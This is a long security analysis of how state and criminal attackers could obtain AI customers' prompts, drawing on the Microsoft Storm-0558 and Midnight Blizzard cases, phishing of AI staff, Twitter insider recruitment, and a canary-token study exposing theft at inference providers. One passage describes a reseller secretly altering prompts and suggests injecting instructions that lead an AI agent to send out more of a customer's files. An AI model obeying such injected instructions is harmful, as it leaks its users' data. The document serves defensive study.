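The State Department found the intrusion before Microsoft did. The department paid for a premium licence that included a log of mailbox access called MailItemsAccessed. Its security team had listed the programs that normally opened the department's mail and written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when anything else opened it. On June 16, 2023, a day after the team first saw unusual activity, the rule produced several alerts. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the team investigated and called Microsoft the same day.

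Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices. On June 26 it discovered that they were using tokens its identity system had never issued. The Board says Microsoft blocked the key on June 24, two days before this discovery, and does not explain the discrepancy. After the block, Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with the key, so investigators could treat any new token signed with it as the hackers' work.

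Few if any of the other victims had bought the same logs. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on June 23 that hackers had taken the department's data on June 21. Records that Microsoft supplied later showed access from June 6. Commerce then turned on the premium logging, but this recorded only new activity because Microsoft had never collected the older entries. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre spent two days gathering victims' devices, particularly iPhones and iPads, because Microsoft had initially suggested that the hackers were stealing tokens from the devices.

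CISA recreated most of the attack and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. Any victim that had this log would therefore have had evidence of the attack, but would have needed to look for it. The Board heard that few organisations analysed this very large log in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to. The State Department's rule drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access.

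### Why the customers' other precautions failed

Strong passwords and two-step verification protect the login, which the hackers skipped. Encrypting stored mail protects against disk theft, but the mail server decrypts messages for any request with a valid token. Avoiding malicious links would not have helped either, because the attack didn't require anyone to click on one.

The FBI told Bacon that he had done nothing wrong. Microsoft had earlier emailed him to suggest that he change his password. He suspected the email was a fraud and changed the password without using its link. But changing a password does not stop someone who can forge tokens. Other victims mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam and ignored them.

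Before Microsoft blocked the key, a customer could have limited the loss mainly by keeping less mail on the server or by encrypting the most sensitive messages with keys that Microsoft did not hold. After the block, passwords and caution became useful again, because the hackers almost immediately tried to get back into the same mailboxes with phishing emails.

### What Microsoft never established

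Microsoft does not know how or when Storm-0558 got the key. Its investigators drew up 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023, the company gave a probable explanation. It said that a signing system had crashed in April 2021, that a copy of the system's memory had wrongly included the key, that staff had moved this copy to a less protected network, and that the hackers had then reached it through an engineer's account.

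Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised that it had never found a memory copy containing the key. It told the Board so in November 2023 but did not correct the public account until March 12, 2024. Microsoft still considers it most likely that the key left the secure environment by mistake and the hackers found it through an engineer's account. Over a year later, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) still described only methods the company "suspects" the group used.

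Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. Microsoft had recently bought Affirmed Networks, a telecoms software company, and given an Affirmed engineer a corporate login. Microsoft believes the hackers had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. They used the device to pose as the engineer and read documents about Microsoft's identity systems. This could explain how they got the key, but Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting the 2021 intrusion to the 2023 one.

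Without the missing evidence, Microsoft cannot show customers that it has fixed the weakness that exposed the key, and it remains unclear whether the group took other keys. Microsoft dated the start of the email theft to May 15, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, since the standard logs went back only 30 days. An AI vendor can delete customers' prompts quickly, so that there is less to steal, and still keep records of who opened them for years, so that investigators have more to work with.

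### Customers' secrets in Microsoft's own mail

A few months later, a Russian group obtained customers' secrets from Microsoft's own corporate email, without opening the customers' mailboxes. The US and UK governments attribute the group, Midnight Blizzard, to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It entered Microsoft's email in late November 2023. Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, and disclosed it a week later (Microsoft, 2024).

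According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024), the group broke in by trying common passwords on a limited number of accounts until one worked. It was an old test account that required no second login step. The group then took over an old test application that still had broad access to Microsoft's corporate systems, and used it to give its own applications permission to read mailboxes.

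The hackers read the mail of senior leaders and of staff in departments such as cybersecurity and legal affairs. They first looked for information about their own group, Midnight Blizzard. Investigators observed this counterintelligence motive at Microsoft, but it is an inference that hackers would want an AI company's investigation files for the same reason.

Some customers had also emailed Microsoft passwords, access keys or other secrets. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the hackers were trying to use these secrets, and that they had used information from the stolen email to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems. In January, the company had seen no evidence that they had accessed source code. As of March, it had still found no evidence that they had compromised the systems Microsoft hosts for customers.

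CISA's *ED 24-02*, an emergency directive made public in April 2024, required affected civilian agencies to reset exposed credentials and check login records for misuse. They had until April 30 to work out what their stolen correspondence contained. CISA (2024) warned that organisations outside government might be affected too.

Those customers could not have detected the intrusion through MailItemsAccessed, because the hackers were reading Microsoft's mailboxes rather than their own. A customer could still find attempts to use a stolen password or key in its own login records.

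### The Board's verdict and Microsoft's repairs

The Board concluded that the 2023 intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It pointed out that other cloud companies had protections Microsoft lacked. After the 2009 break-in, for example, Google rebuilt its identity system to record as many tokens as possible in a database when it issues them, so a forged token has no matching entry.

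Some of the protections the Board recommends look more reliable than others. Replacing old keys would have made the 2016 key useless, but a thief with lasting access might have stolen a newer one, and nobody can rule that out without knowing how the theft happened. Google's database would catch a forged token no matter how the thief got the key.

In *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (2024), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every issue the Board raised and apologised. Of the Board's 25 recommendations, 16 applied to Microsoft, and Smith told Congress that the company was acting on all of them. During the review, however, Microsoft had told the Board that the errors in its September 2023 account were "not material". The Board disagreed because customers were relying on that account to judge their own risk. The Record's report on the hearing,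 *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024), says Smith deflected criticism at times.

At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Mark Green, said that the intrusion was not sophisticated (Miller, 2024, *TRANSCRIPT*). The FBI and CISA had told the Board that the operation was highly sophisticated, particularly in the hackers' grasp of identity systems. Green's description fits Microsoft's mistakes better than it fits the operation, which required a well-guarded key and a flaw that Microsoft had not noticed. The operation probably rates OC4 on RAND's scale of attackers, the level of a standard operation by a leading state service. By contrast, a lone professional, rated OC2, could guess the password of a test account.

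Microsoft started a repair programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, and by mid-2024 the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on it. Microsoft's own figures, mostly from *Secure Future Initiative what's new* and *Securing our future* (2026), show considerable progress.

| Weakness | Later change |
|---|---|
| Staff replaced consumer signing keys by hand, then stopped | Automatic replacement and storage in protected hardware, announced in September 2024 |
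| Different services checked tokens with different code | A standard library checks more than 94 percent of business tokens within Microsoft (November 2025) |
| No logs of the key's theft | Minimum retention of two years for security logs; 72 percent of services use the standard log format (November 2025) |
| Customers paid extra for detailed mailbox logs | Microsoft gave them to more customers in 2023 |
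| An old test account had no second login step | Phishing-resistant login covers 99.97 percent of user and device pairs at Microsoft (July 2026) |

Microsoft has also moved about 95 percent of the machines that sign business tokens to confidential computing, which hides data in use from the machine's operator. It added identifiers that let customers trace everything done after a single login, as Practical 365's *Practical Protection* reports. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as complete and three as nearly complete, and reports significant progress on twelve.

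In July 2025 an outside security researcher, Dirk-jan Mollema, found a flaw that showed the limits of this work. His *One Token to rule them all* describes the flaw, which was in the tokens that Microsoft's internal services used to act on behalf of users. It would have let him take over the identity system of any Microsoft business customer, and requesting the tokens left no log. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of his report. Expert Insights' *Critical Entra ID Flaw Allowed Global Admin Impersonation Across All Tenants* found no indication that anyone had exploited it, but that is weak reassurance when part of the attack leaves no record. Practical 365's *Death by Token* notes that the flaw had gone unnoticed throughout the repair programme.

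### How far the case applies to AI companies

Any lesson the Microsoft case holds for AI companies is an inference from how online logins work and from what the companies publish about storage. The closest parallel is a chat account, where saved conversations sit behind a login much as email does. If the service accepted a forged token, a thief could see whatever the user can see, including uploaded files and perhaps linked mailboxes.

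A thief might be able to get into AI customers' accounts without breaking into the AI company. The stolen Microsoft key could also have given access to other companies' applications that accept Microsoft sign-ins, if those applications accepted tokens signed with that key. Microsoft is confident that Storm-0558 used the key only for email. But an AI service that relies on another company for logins depends on the security of that company's keys. The Board notes that a token database like Google's cannot protect such outside services. WorkOS, the login provider that OpenAI and Anthropic share, may hold few prompts, but a thief who broke into it could get into accounts at the AI companies if they accept its confirmation that a user has logged in.

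Companies that rent cloud servers depend on their provider in a similar way. An attacker using the flaw Mollema found could have extended their access to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. An AI company that managed its Azure servers through Microsoft's identity system would therefore have been exposed even if it had made no mistakes itself.

Differences in storage weaken the parallel. A mailbox can hold years of correspondence, and a thief can copy all of it in an hour. Copies of a business's API requests stay in an abuse log for up to 30 days, but a forged user login would not normally open that log. The thief could use the account and read any files or conversations stored there. If the customer had zero data retention and nothing stored, there would be no past prompts to read. The case therefore applies best to saved chats and least to API traffic that the company does not keep.

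OpenAI and Anthropic are younger and smaller than Microsoft, which could help or hurt their security. Microsoft designed its consumer identity system more than 20 years ago, and much of its trouble came from old keys, old test accounts and an acquired company's laptop. OpenAI and Anthropic have had less time to accumulate such leftovers, though any start-up they buy may bring some. But they also have far fewer engineers to assign to a repair as large as Microsoft's. Being large doesn't have to prevent such a repair, since Google was already very large when it rebuilt its identity system after the 2009 break-in.

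The Russian intrusion may be the closer parallel to the risk of using AI agents. Passwords were in the stolen emails only because Microsoft's customers had put them there, whereas an agent may send access keys to the model as part of its ordinary work. Support cases at Intercom can also contain access keys. A customer that discovers such a theft can replace its keys if it knows which ones it sent.

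To detect a forged login, a government department would need a log of every time a person or program opened its saved conversations, including access by the vendor's staff. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs for all business data at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. Anthropic's promised log of its reviewers' access would cover part of what is needed, but a customer can build an alert like "Big Yellow Taxi" only if it receives the entries.

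## State operations against AI companies and their staff

There is no publicly confirmed case of an intelligence service taking customers' prompts from a frontier AI company. The public record does include a few attempts against the companies' staff and people who deal with them, and one successful intrusion that nobody has attributed to a state.

| When | Target | Method | Known result | Suspected attacker |
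|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI's internal forum | Not published | The hacker copied details of AI designs | OpenAI saw no link to a state |
| May 2024 | Fewer than ten people linked to OpenAI | Malware in emails from a supposed ChatGPT user | Filters stopped the emails to work accounts | Suspected China-based group, on limited evidence |
| February and July 2026 | Fewer than ten AI policy experts outside the companies | Emails in the names of real people, then a fake login page | No reported loss | China-aligned group, judged by its malware, servers and targets |

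### The attempts on OpenAI

In 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, The New York Times reported in July 2024. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* repeats the newspaper's finding that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. According to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, they did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they did not think a foreign government was involved.

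OpenAI therefore ruled out state involvement in the intrusion without help from the agency best placed to check. Fortune (2024) connects the intrusion to a warning from Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, who told the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. Even if such a forum holds no customer data, a later thief could use it to learn which systems hold prompts and who runs them. The hackers who read Microsoft customers' email in 2023 had earlier read Microsoft's internal documents about its login systems.

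OpenAI learned of the 2024 attempt when an outside security team warned it that a group called SweetSpecter was emailing some of its employees at work and personal addresses. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Anyone who opened the file inside would have seen a list of plausible ChatGPT error messages while a program called SugarGh0st RAT started in the background. It would have let the hackers run commands, take screenshots and copy data.

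An attacker could steal customers' text with screenshots alone, because moderators and support workers see it in readable form. OpenAI does not say what jobs the recipients of the emails held. It says its security systems kept the emails out of work inboxes, but it does not say what happened to those sent to personal accounts, which company filters do not normally cover.

Proofpoint, an email security company that analysed the campaign, found that all the targets appeared to be connected to one leading US AI organisation. Its evidence that the operators were Chinese came mostly from traces of the Chinese language in earlier attacks. It considered the malware unsophisticated and could not link the emails to a specific state objective with high confidence. On RAND's scale of attackers, the emails look like the work of an OC2 or OC3 group, so blocking them is weak evidence of how OpenAI would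 fare against a leading state service (OC4).

SweetSpecter attacked OpenAI and also used ChatGPT. OpenAI found accounts on the group's infrastructure, and their users had asked which themes would interest government employees and which attachment names would avoid being blocked.

### Borrowing an AI company's name

Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes a different China-aligned group, TA419, which impersonated trusted people in AI to approach outsiders. In February 2026, the group emailed an AI policy analyst at a US think tank, posing as a senior Anthropic employee. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the subject line was a request for feedback on the military use of Claude. From July 8, TA419 posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office, and later as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker.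 In these emails, it invited experts to join a fictitious AI policy committee or help with a Senate report on export controls.

People who replied received a link to a fake OneDrive login page. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the page forwarded whatever the victim typed to Microsoft's real login service. The password and one-time code therefore worked, and the hackers could copy the session cookie that kept the victim logged in. Their software also ticked "Keep me signed in" to make the cookie last longer. Passkeys resist this trick because the user's device will use them only on the genuine site.

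The hackers were after email, and no published report mentions a stolen password. But a stolen Microsoft session could also give them access to an AI account if the user signs in to it through Microsoft. The login would look normal to the AI company.

AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) names one target, the former White House official Alex Engler, who found the email slightly off and checked with others in his field. Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage. Proofpoint thinks the choice of targets shows an interest in US policymaking as well as technology. If so, policy staff's questions to a chatbot would also interest the hackers.

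### What Google has and has not seen

Google investigates hacks of its own products and, through its subsidiary Mandiant, of many other companies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported no direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threat groups, the skilled and usually state-backed hackers that investigators track for years.

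The statement covers only attacks on models and products that Google observed, and Google presumably sees less of OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal networks than of its own. It might not cover an email to a moderator, a bribe or a break-in at a support contractor, although each could expose customers' text.

Google saw many attempts to copy Gemini's abilities by sending it large numbers of prompts, more than 100,000 in one campaign. It traced the attempts to companies and researchers around the world. Such attempts do not normally threaten users' confidentiality.

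In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group added that frontier models remained highly resistant to direct compromise and that attackers were turning to the software around them. Its main example was LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting programs to several AI providers. A criminal group called TeamPCP compromised it and used it to steal access keys. The group made money from the keys through partnerships with extortion gangs, but an intelligence service could use the same method or buy the keys.

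Google's September update reported that state espionage groups and extortion gangs increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models between April and June (Coker, 2026, *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*). AI labs were among the targets, but Coker names none and mentions no successful state intrusion at one. The extortion gangs stole prompts from companies in technology, healthcare and other industries. The prompts are listed with models and source code, so they were probably instructions the companies had written for their own AI systems, not customers' questions.

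Coker names only one state campaign, by UNC6508, a Chinese group that broke into medical, academic and military research institutions in North America. iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities* dates the activity from September 2023 to November 2025, and AI was only one of several subjects the group looked for. The campaign is therefore good evidence that a state wants AI research, but weaker evidence that such attacks increased in 2026.

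### How Saudi Arabia recruited inside Twitter

An intelligence service can avoid a company's defences against hackers by recruiting someone who already has access. The known insider cases at AI companies involve technology rather than user data. In March 2024, for example, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for a Chinese firm (Bloomberg, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, 2024). A jury convicted him in January 2026. The best-documented case of recruiting insiders to obtain user data took place at Twitter in 2014 and 2015.

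Ahmad Abouammo, one of two employees described in US court records, handled Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East. His job included contact with Saudi officials, among them Bader al-Asaker, who ran the private office of Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince. In December 2014 al-Asaker met Abouammo in London and gave him a luxury watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. Abouammo then began looking up the email address and phone number behind Mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the Saudi royal family of corruption. Al-Asaker also paid $100,000 into a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father, and another $100,000 after Abouammo left Twitter in May 2015.

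By then the Saudis had a second source, Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer who helped keep Twitter's site running. An intermediary with a social media marketing business brought him to meet al-Asaker's group in Washington. Within about a week, Alzabarah started opening user records he did not need for his job. Between May and November 2015 he looked at more than 6,000 accounts, including 33 on which Saudi police had asked Twitter for emergency disclosures. Prosecutors described no cash payments to him like those Abouammo received. In his private notes he wrote of wanting a job that would secure his family's future, and he later worked for an organisation connected to al-Asaker.

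The charges centred on account data rather than private messages, but details such as email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses were enough for a government trying to identify anonymous critics.

The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter about Alzabarah in late 2015, so the company apparently did not discover the operation by itself. Managers confronted him on December 2. He admitted looking at the data, said he had done so out of curiosity, and flew to Saudi Arabia with his family the next day. Twitter soon warned a few dozen users that state-backed hackers might have targeted them, but did not mention an employee.

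Prosecutors brought charges in November 2019. Alzabarah and the intermediary have never stood trial. In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo on six of eleven counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent and falsifying a record. The record was an invoice he had created while FBI agents were at his home in Seattle. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison and ordered him to give up $242,000. An appeals court upheld the convictions in December 2024 but ordered a new sentencing. A year later the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether prosecutors could try the invoice charge in San Francisco, a question that did not affect the foreign agent conviction.

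Al-Asaker's payments to Abouammo were well below the $1 million that RAND allows for an OC3 operation, and neither employee needed hacking skills.

### Who could do this at an AI company

Abuse reviewers, outside moderators and support workers can see customer text. So can staff who answer court orders, because they must find and export the data. Engineers who run the storage and inference systems may also be able to reach the text, even if they have no reason to read it.

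OpenAI has told business customers that only two groups can access their data: authorised employees, for engineering support, abuse investigation and legal compliance, and contractors who check for misuse. Anthropic makes a more specific promise for its most capable models. It says that a small approved group reviews flagged conversations and that the reviewers cannot alter the log.

These rules cover people like Abouammo better than people like Alzabarah. Abouammo looked up accounts with an official tool, much as a reviewer opens a flagged conversation. Alzabarah was an engineer, and an engineer at an AI company may be able to copy text from a server's memory or a backup without opening the review tool. A log of reviewers' access would record this copying only if it also covered the servers and backups, and the companies publish little about whether their logs do.

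Someone also has to act on the logs. Alzabarah opened more than 40 accounts on an average working day, which a simple limit should have caught. Such a limit would miss an employee who opens only three accounts a month, so the company would have to require a reason for each access, such as a case number, and have a second person check it.

AI companies already use such checks for model weights. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that two people must approve access to the weights of its most capable models and that it was limiting how much data could leave its systems. The data limit would do little to protect prompts, which are small. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, this security standard was not meant to stop employees whom a state had compromised.

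An intelligence service can also get its own people hired. In June 2025 US prosecutors said that North Koreans with false or stolen identities had obtained remote jobs at more than 100 US companies. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, told the Senate in 2022 that the FBI had warned the company of at least one Chinese agent on its payroll. Twitter disputed his broader account of its security.

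### Few successes or few disclosures

The thin public record could mean that states have rarely succeeded against AI companies, or that their successes have stayed hidden.

Some evidence supports the first explanation. OpenAI's filters stopped emails from a group that had used the same malware elsewhere, and Google saw no direct attacks by advanced groups in 2025. Spies may also have had easier options. TA419 targeted the experts' mailboxes, where it might find finished memos as well as questions.

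Outsiders discovered much of what is known about these operations. A security team told OpenAI about SweetSpecter, intelligence officials told Twitter about Alzabarah, and the State Department told Microsoft about the theft of its email. UNC6508 stayed inside research networks for more than a year. Google told CyberScoop that the known victims are probably only a fraction of the total.

Companies also have more reason to publish failed attacks than successful ones. OpenAI described the emails it had blocked, but the public learned of the forum intrusion from anonymous sources, about 15 months after the staff did. Most US state data breach laws cover listed kinds of personal information, such as social security numbers. They might not require a company to announce the theft of a customer's negotiating plan, though the company's contract might require it to warn the customer privately.

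A rough calculation shows how much can be inferred from the lack of a known case. Suppose each successful theft has a one in five chance of having become public by now. The chance that all would still be secret is then 51 percent for three thefts (0.8³) and 11 percent for ten (0.8¹⁰), so the lack of a known case would be fair evidence against ten thefts but hardly any against three. If the chance of exposure is only one in twenty, ten thefts would all stay secret 60 percent of the time. These figures are for independent thefts. Investigators who find one operation by a group often find its others, so several thefts by one careful group could be more likely to all stay secret than the figures suggest.

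The chance of exposure probably depends on the attacker. Crude emails to many employees tend to get noticed, so the record gives some reason to think that OC2 and OC3 groups have not often succeeded at the frontier companies. It is much weaker evidence about the best state services, whose attacks mostly stay secret, according to many of RAND's experts. It is weakest for recent operations. The Twitter case took nearly three years to reach the press and four to reach a court, so a recruitment that began at an AI company in 2025 might not become public until 2028 or later.

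## Prompts taken from inference companies and subcontractors

The evidence of stolen prompts is much more direct at smaller AI companies. In 2026, a research team sent prompts containing fake secrets to inference companies and then saw strangers try to use the secrets. Inference companies run models, often ones made by others, and sell the output through an API.

Customers may not know which inference company handles their prompts. Many developers use a router such as OpenRouter, which accepts requests for many models through one interface and sends each request to a company that runs the chosen model. That company may forward the request to another. Every company along the way can read the whole prompt and answer, as anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) points out.

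### Two million prompts with fake secrets

From July to November 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer of the US cybersecurity company Dragos, and his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. He published the results on November 19 in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). Each prompt contained a unique web link and fake credentials, such as a key to an empty account at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. According to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the team also used server passwords and references to private code collections. The team sent each of these fake secrets, known as canary tokens, only once and to one company, and it controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use them.

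Suppose the team makes a new AWS key and sends it to company A in a single prompt at 10 a.m., and someone tries to log in with it at 3 p.m. The key is random, too long to guess, and has never appeared anywhere else. Whoever used it must have got it from that prompt, directly or through someone else, even if company A has no record of a break-in. The time of the prompt also shows when company A was leaking.

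A token does not show where on the route a prompt leaked. If company A passed the prompt to company B, either could have leaked it. The team could narrow this down by comparing tests, for example sending similar prompts to different models at the same company.

A visit to a link is weaker evidence of theft than an attempt to use a password, because software opens links for ordinary reasons, such as checking them for malware. The timing of visits can help explain them. In one test, a large US company kept visiting a link for more than two months after a single request to its search service, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The first visit may have been part of answering the request, but the later ones mean the company had kept at least the link.

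### Three break-ins that the companies had missed

Moore found thieves inside at least three inference companies, which he did not name. The earliest break-in began in mid-July, and none of the three companies knew about the thefts until his team told them.

In the largest case, the team sent one company a couple of hundred AWS keys, each in its own request, during a few short periods in late October. The thieves took every request, including some that the company rejected before any model ran, so they were apparently copying traffic where it first arrived rather than on the machines that run the models.

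The thieves took all of the roughly 200 test requests, which suggests that they were not sampling at random. If they had copied a random 98 percent of the traffic, the chance of getting every test request would have been less than 2 percent (0.98²⁰⁰). They may have copied everything, but they could also have filtered for requests containing AWS keys, which have a recognisable format. Dragos believes they almost certainly copied real customers' requests too. This seems likely for requests that contained keys, but less certain for those without, such as an official's question about a tariff offer.

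The thieves tested some of the keys within hours. They looked for stored files and more passwords, tried to add new users to keep their access, and tried to create keys for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The bait keys led to tens of thousands of requests to AWS. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that on November 1 the same attacker added ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing computer defences, but used it only to check that the keys still worked. Secrets from two of the three companies were used on one rented server, so one attacker had probably broken into both.

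This looks like the work of criminals, because trying hundreds of keys within days is likely to set off alarms and Bedrock access is easy to resell. On RAND's scale of attackers, the thieves were probably at OC2 (a lone professional) or OC3 (a crime syndicate). The same theft at a frontier company would probably take a group at OC4 or above.

### Sellers who keep the prompts

Some prompts leaked without a break-in. In one online marketplace for inference, each request goes to the reseller with the lowest price. Moore found that some resellers offered the lowest prices and logged whatever customers sent. The resellers he traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections.

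One of them was using a Mac on a home connection in France. This person took passwords from two prompts, tried to log in to the servers by hand, and tested several AWS keys from the same computer. The team had sent one of those keys to a different router rather than directly to the marketplace. That router was passing some of its traffic to the marketplace without its customers being told. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped.

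The team also traced about 2,000 routes that prompts took and found several hundred systems it could not identify. One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens (words or parts of words) to every prompt. The Hacker News gives no reason for this, but the added tokens show that a seller can change a prompt as well as read it. A hostile seller could add instructions for an AI agent to open more of a customer's files and include them in its next request.

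Running such a shop takes little money and no hacking skill, so even an amateur attacker (OC1) could do it. An intelligence service could also undercut every other seller, because it would not need to make a profit. The method would suit bulk collection better than targeted collection, since the service would have to wait for a ministry or one of the ministry's suppliers to buy from its shop. There is no public evidence that a service has tried it.

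A reseller can also expose prompts by accident. In October 2026, the research outlet Cybernews found that 302.ai, which sells access to many models, had left 17.6 million files in open online storage. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that they included more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026) reports that they also included business documents. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious outsider copied the files, but an intelligence service that found the storage before Cybernews did could have taken them without breaking in.

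### The links that MiniMax opened

Moore's clearest example of a company ignoring privacy settings was a Chinese AI company. Between July and October, its systems opened links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models. They opened links from about two-thirds of the prompts the team had marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, so the markings evidently did not reduce collection.

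Moore did not name the company, but Reuters reported on November 26 that it was MiniMax, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026). By then OpenRouter had emailed a warning to customers who had used MiniMax's models. The Korean report *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) covers that email.

According to the email, someone or something outside OpenRouter opened the links 40 to 130 hours after the requests ended. A filter that checks prompts as they arrive would normally have opened them at once, so the delay suggests that MiniMax had stored at least part of the text. Similar tests on other models at the same companies produced no visits, with one exception. This points to MiniMax rather than to the companies in between. Nobody used the AWS keys in these prompts, which sets the case apart from the three break-ins.

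Using another provider did not necessarily keep prompts from MiniMax. Atlas Cloud, Novita and StreamLake told OpenRouter that they had forwarded requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax. Atlas Cloud is a US company, so a customer who chose it to keep prompts away from China could still have sent them there. Other companies can often run MiniMax's models themselves, so a customer could reasonably have assumed that their chosen provider was doing so.

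In an explanation published on November 24, MiniMax said that a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. OpenRouter had identified some of these requests as marked for zero data retention. MiniMax said it had switched off the mechanism wherever it had confirmed its use, and had deleted the links from the logs, which it said held only links and internet addresses. Apart from the opening of the links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

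The date the link-opening stopped supports this account. MiniMax had told StreamLake that content moderation was on until October 22 and zero data retention was on afterwards. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) reports that the link-opening stopped the same day. A monitoring system could have worked through stored links in batches, which would explain the delay of several days.

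Other events are harder to explain. Twenty-four days after the team sent one of the prompts, someone posted the secret link in it to a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app owned by ByteDance. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Moore had told the company only the link's first eight characters. The Hacker News concludes that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt.

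That conclusion may go too far, because a log that held only links would also have contained this link in full. Perhaps MiniMax's staff were investigating Moore's report, searched the log for the eight characters and sent colleagues what they found. That would be fairly innocent, but it would still mean that people, not only an automatic scanner, could read material from a customer's prompt weeks later.

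After October 22, a program running on another cloud tried to download private code collections that the team had mentioned only in prompts to MiniMax's models. The team also saw unusual traffic from the Moscow area connected with the links, though it could not confirm that anyone there had opened them. MiniMax did not comment on the Feishu chat or the attempted downloads, according to The News International. Neither MiniMax nor OpenRouter has published full records of what MiniMax kept and who had access to it.

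Atlas Cloud stopped sending traffic to MiniMax. It told users of three MiniMax models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed, check their prompts and answers for keys, passwords and private links, and cancel any they found. Cancelling them protects a server, but it can't make other information in a prompt, such as a negotiating plan, secret again once someone has read it.

### Why zero data retention did not protect the prompts

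In the largest break-in, the thieves copied requests as they arrived, before the company could delete them. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. Zero data retention only reduces the number of old prompts an intruder can find.

The setting also works only if every company that handles the request honours it. A router may honour it but pass the prompt to a reseller that does not, or to one that forwards the prompt to the model's developer. If a router secretly sends traffic to a marketplace, the customer cannot find out whose promise to check.

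Security systems are another common exception. MiniMax's monitoring system took links from prompts that customers had asked the company not to store. OpenAI and Google also keep some content that their classifiers flag, but they describe these exceptions in their terms, so a customer can decide in advance whether to accept them.

Some OpenRouter users may have overestimated their protection. Turning off training in the account settings excludes companies that train models on prompts, but not companies that only store them. By default, OpenRouter allows companies that may store data. A developer can exclude them with a separate setting, or limit a request to models offered with zero data retention.

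OpenRouter announced its response on November 22 in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It removed three inference companies and stripped 125 endpoints of their zero data retention status. An endpoint is a company's access point for a particular model, so one company can have many. Moore's team had flagged some of the 125, but OpenRouter included others as a precaution, so the number is not a count of leaks. OpenRouter said it had notified all customers who might be affected and was adapting Moore's method for regular tests. It was also checking network routes for hidden forwarding, and companies would have to pass validation to regain the status.

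As of December 1, OpenRouter had not named the three companies it removed. They may not be the three where Moore found thieves, because OpenRouter also acted against companies that had broken their privacy promises. OpenRouter links to notices from Novita, Phala and Together. Together's notice covers prompts that leaked in June and July, including some weeks before Moore's tests began.

OpenRouter said the findings did not show a breach of its own systems. This makes little difference to its customers, because OpenRouter chose, or helped them choose, the companies that received their prompts. Regular tests should make the zero data retention label more reliable, since until now it has been based largely on the inference companies' own statements.

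### What the tokens cannot detect

Canary tokens do not show whom a thief works for. Moore's team could see a rented server and a home connection in France, but anyone can rent a server, and a state employee could use a home connection.

Tokens also reveal a theft only if the thief uses the planted secret. A spy who steals a trade official's prompt wants the tariff offer and can ignore the AWS key next to it. A careful spy would suspect that the key was a trap. Reading the stolen text on an offline computer triggers nothing. The method therefore works well against criminals who hunt for passwords but poorly against intelligence services. There were at least three break-ins across the companies Moore tested.

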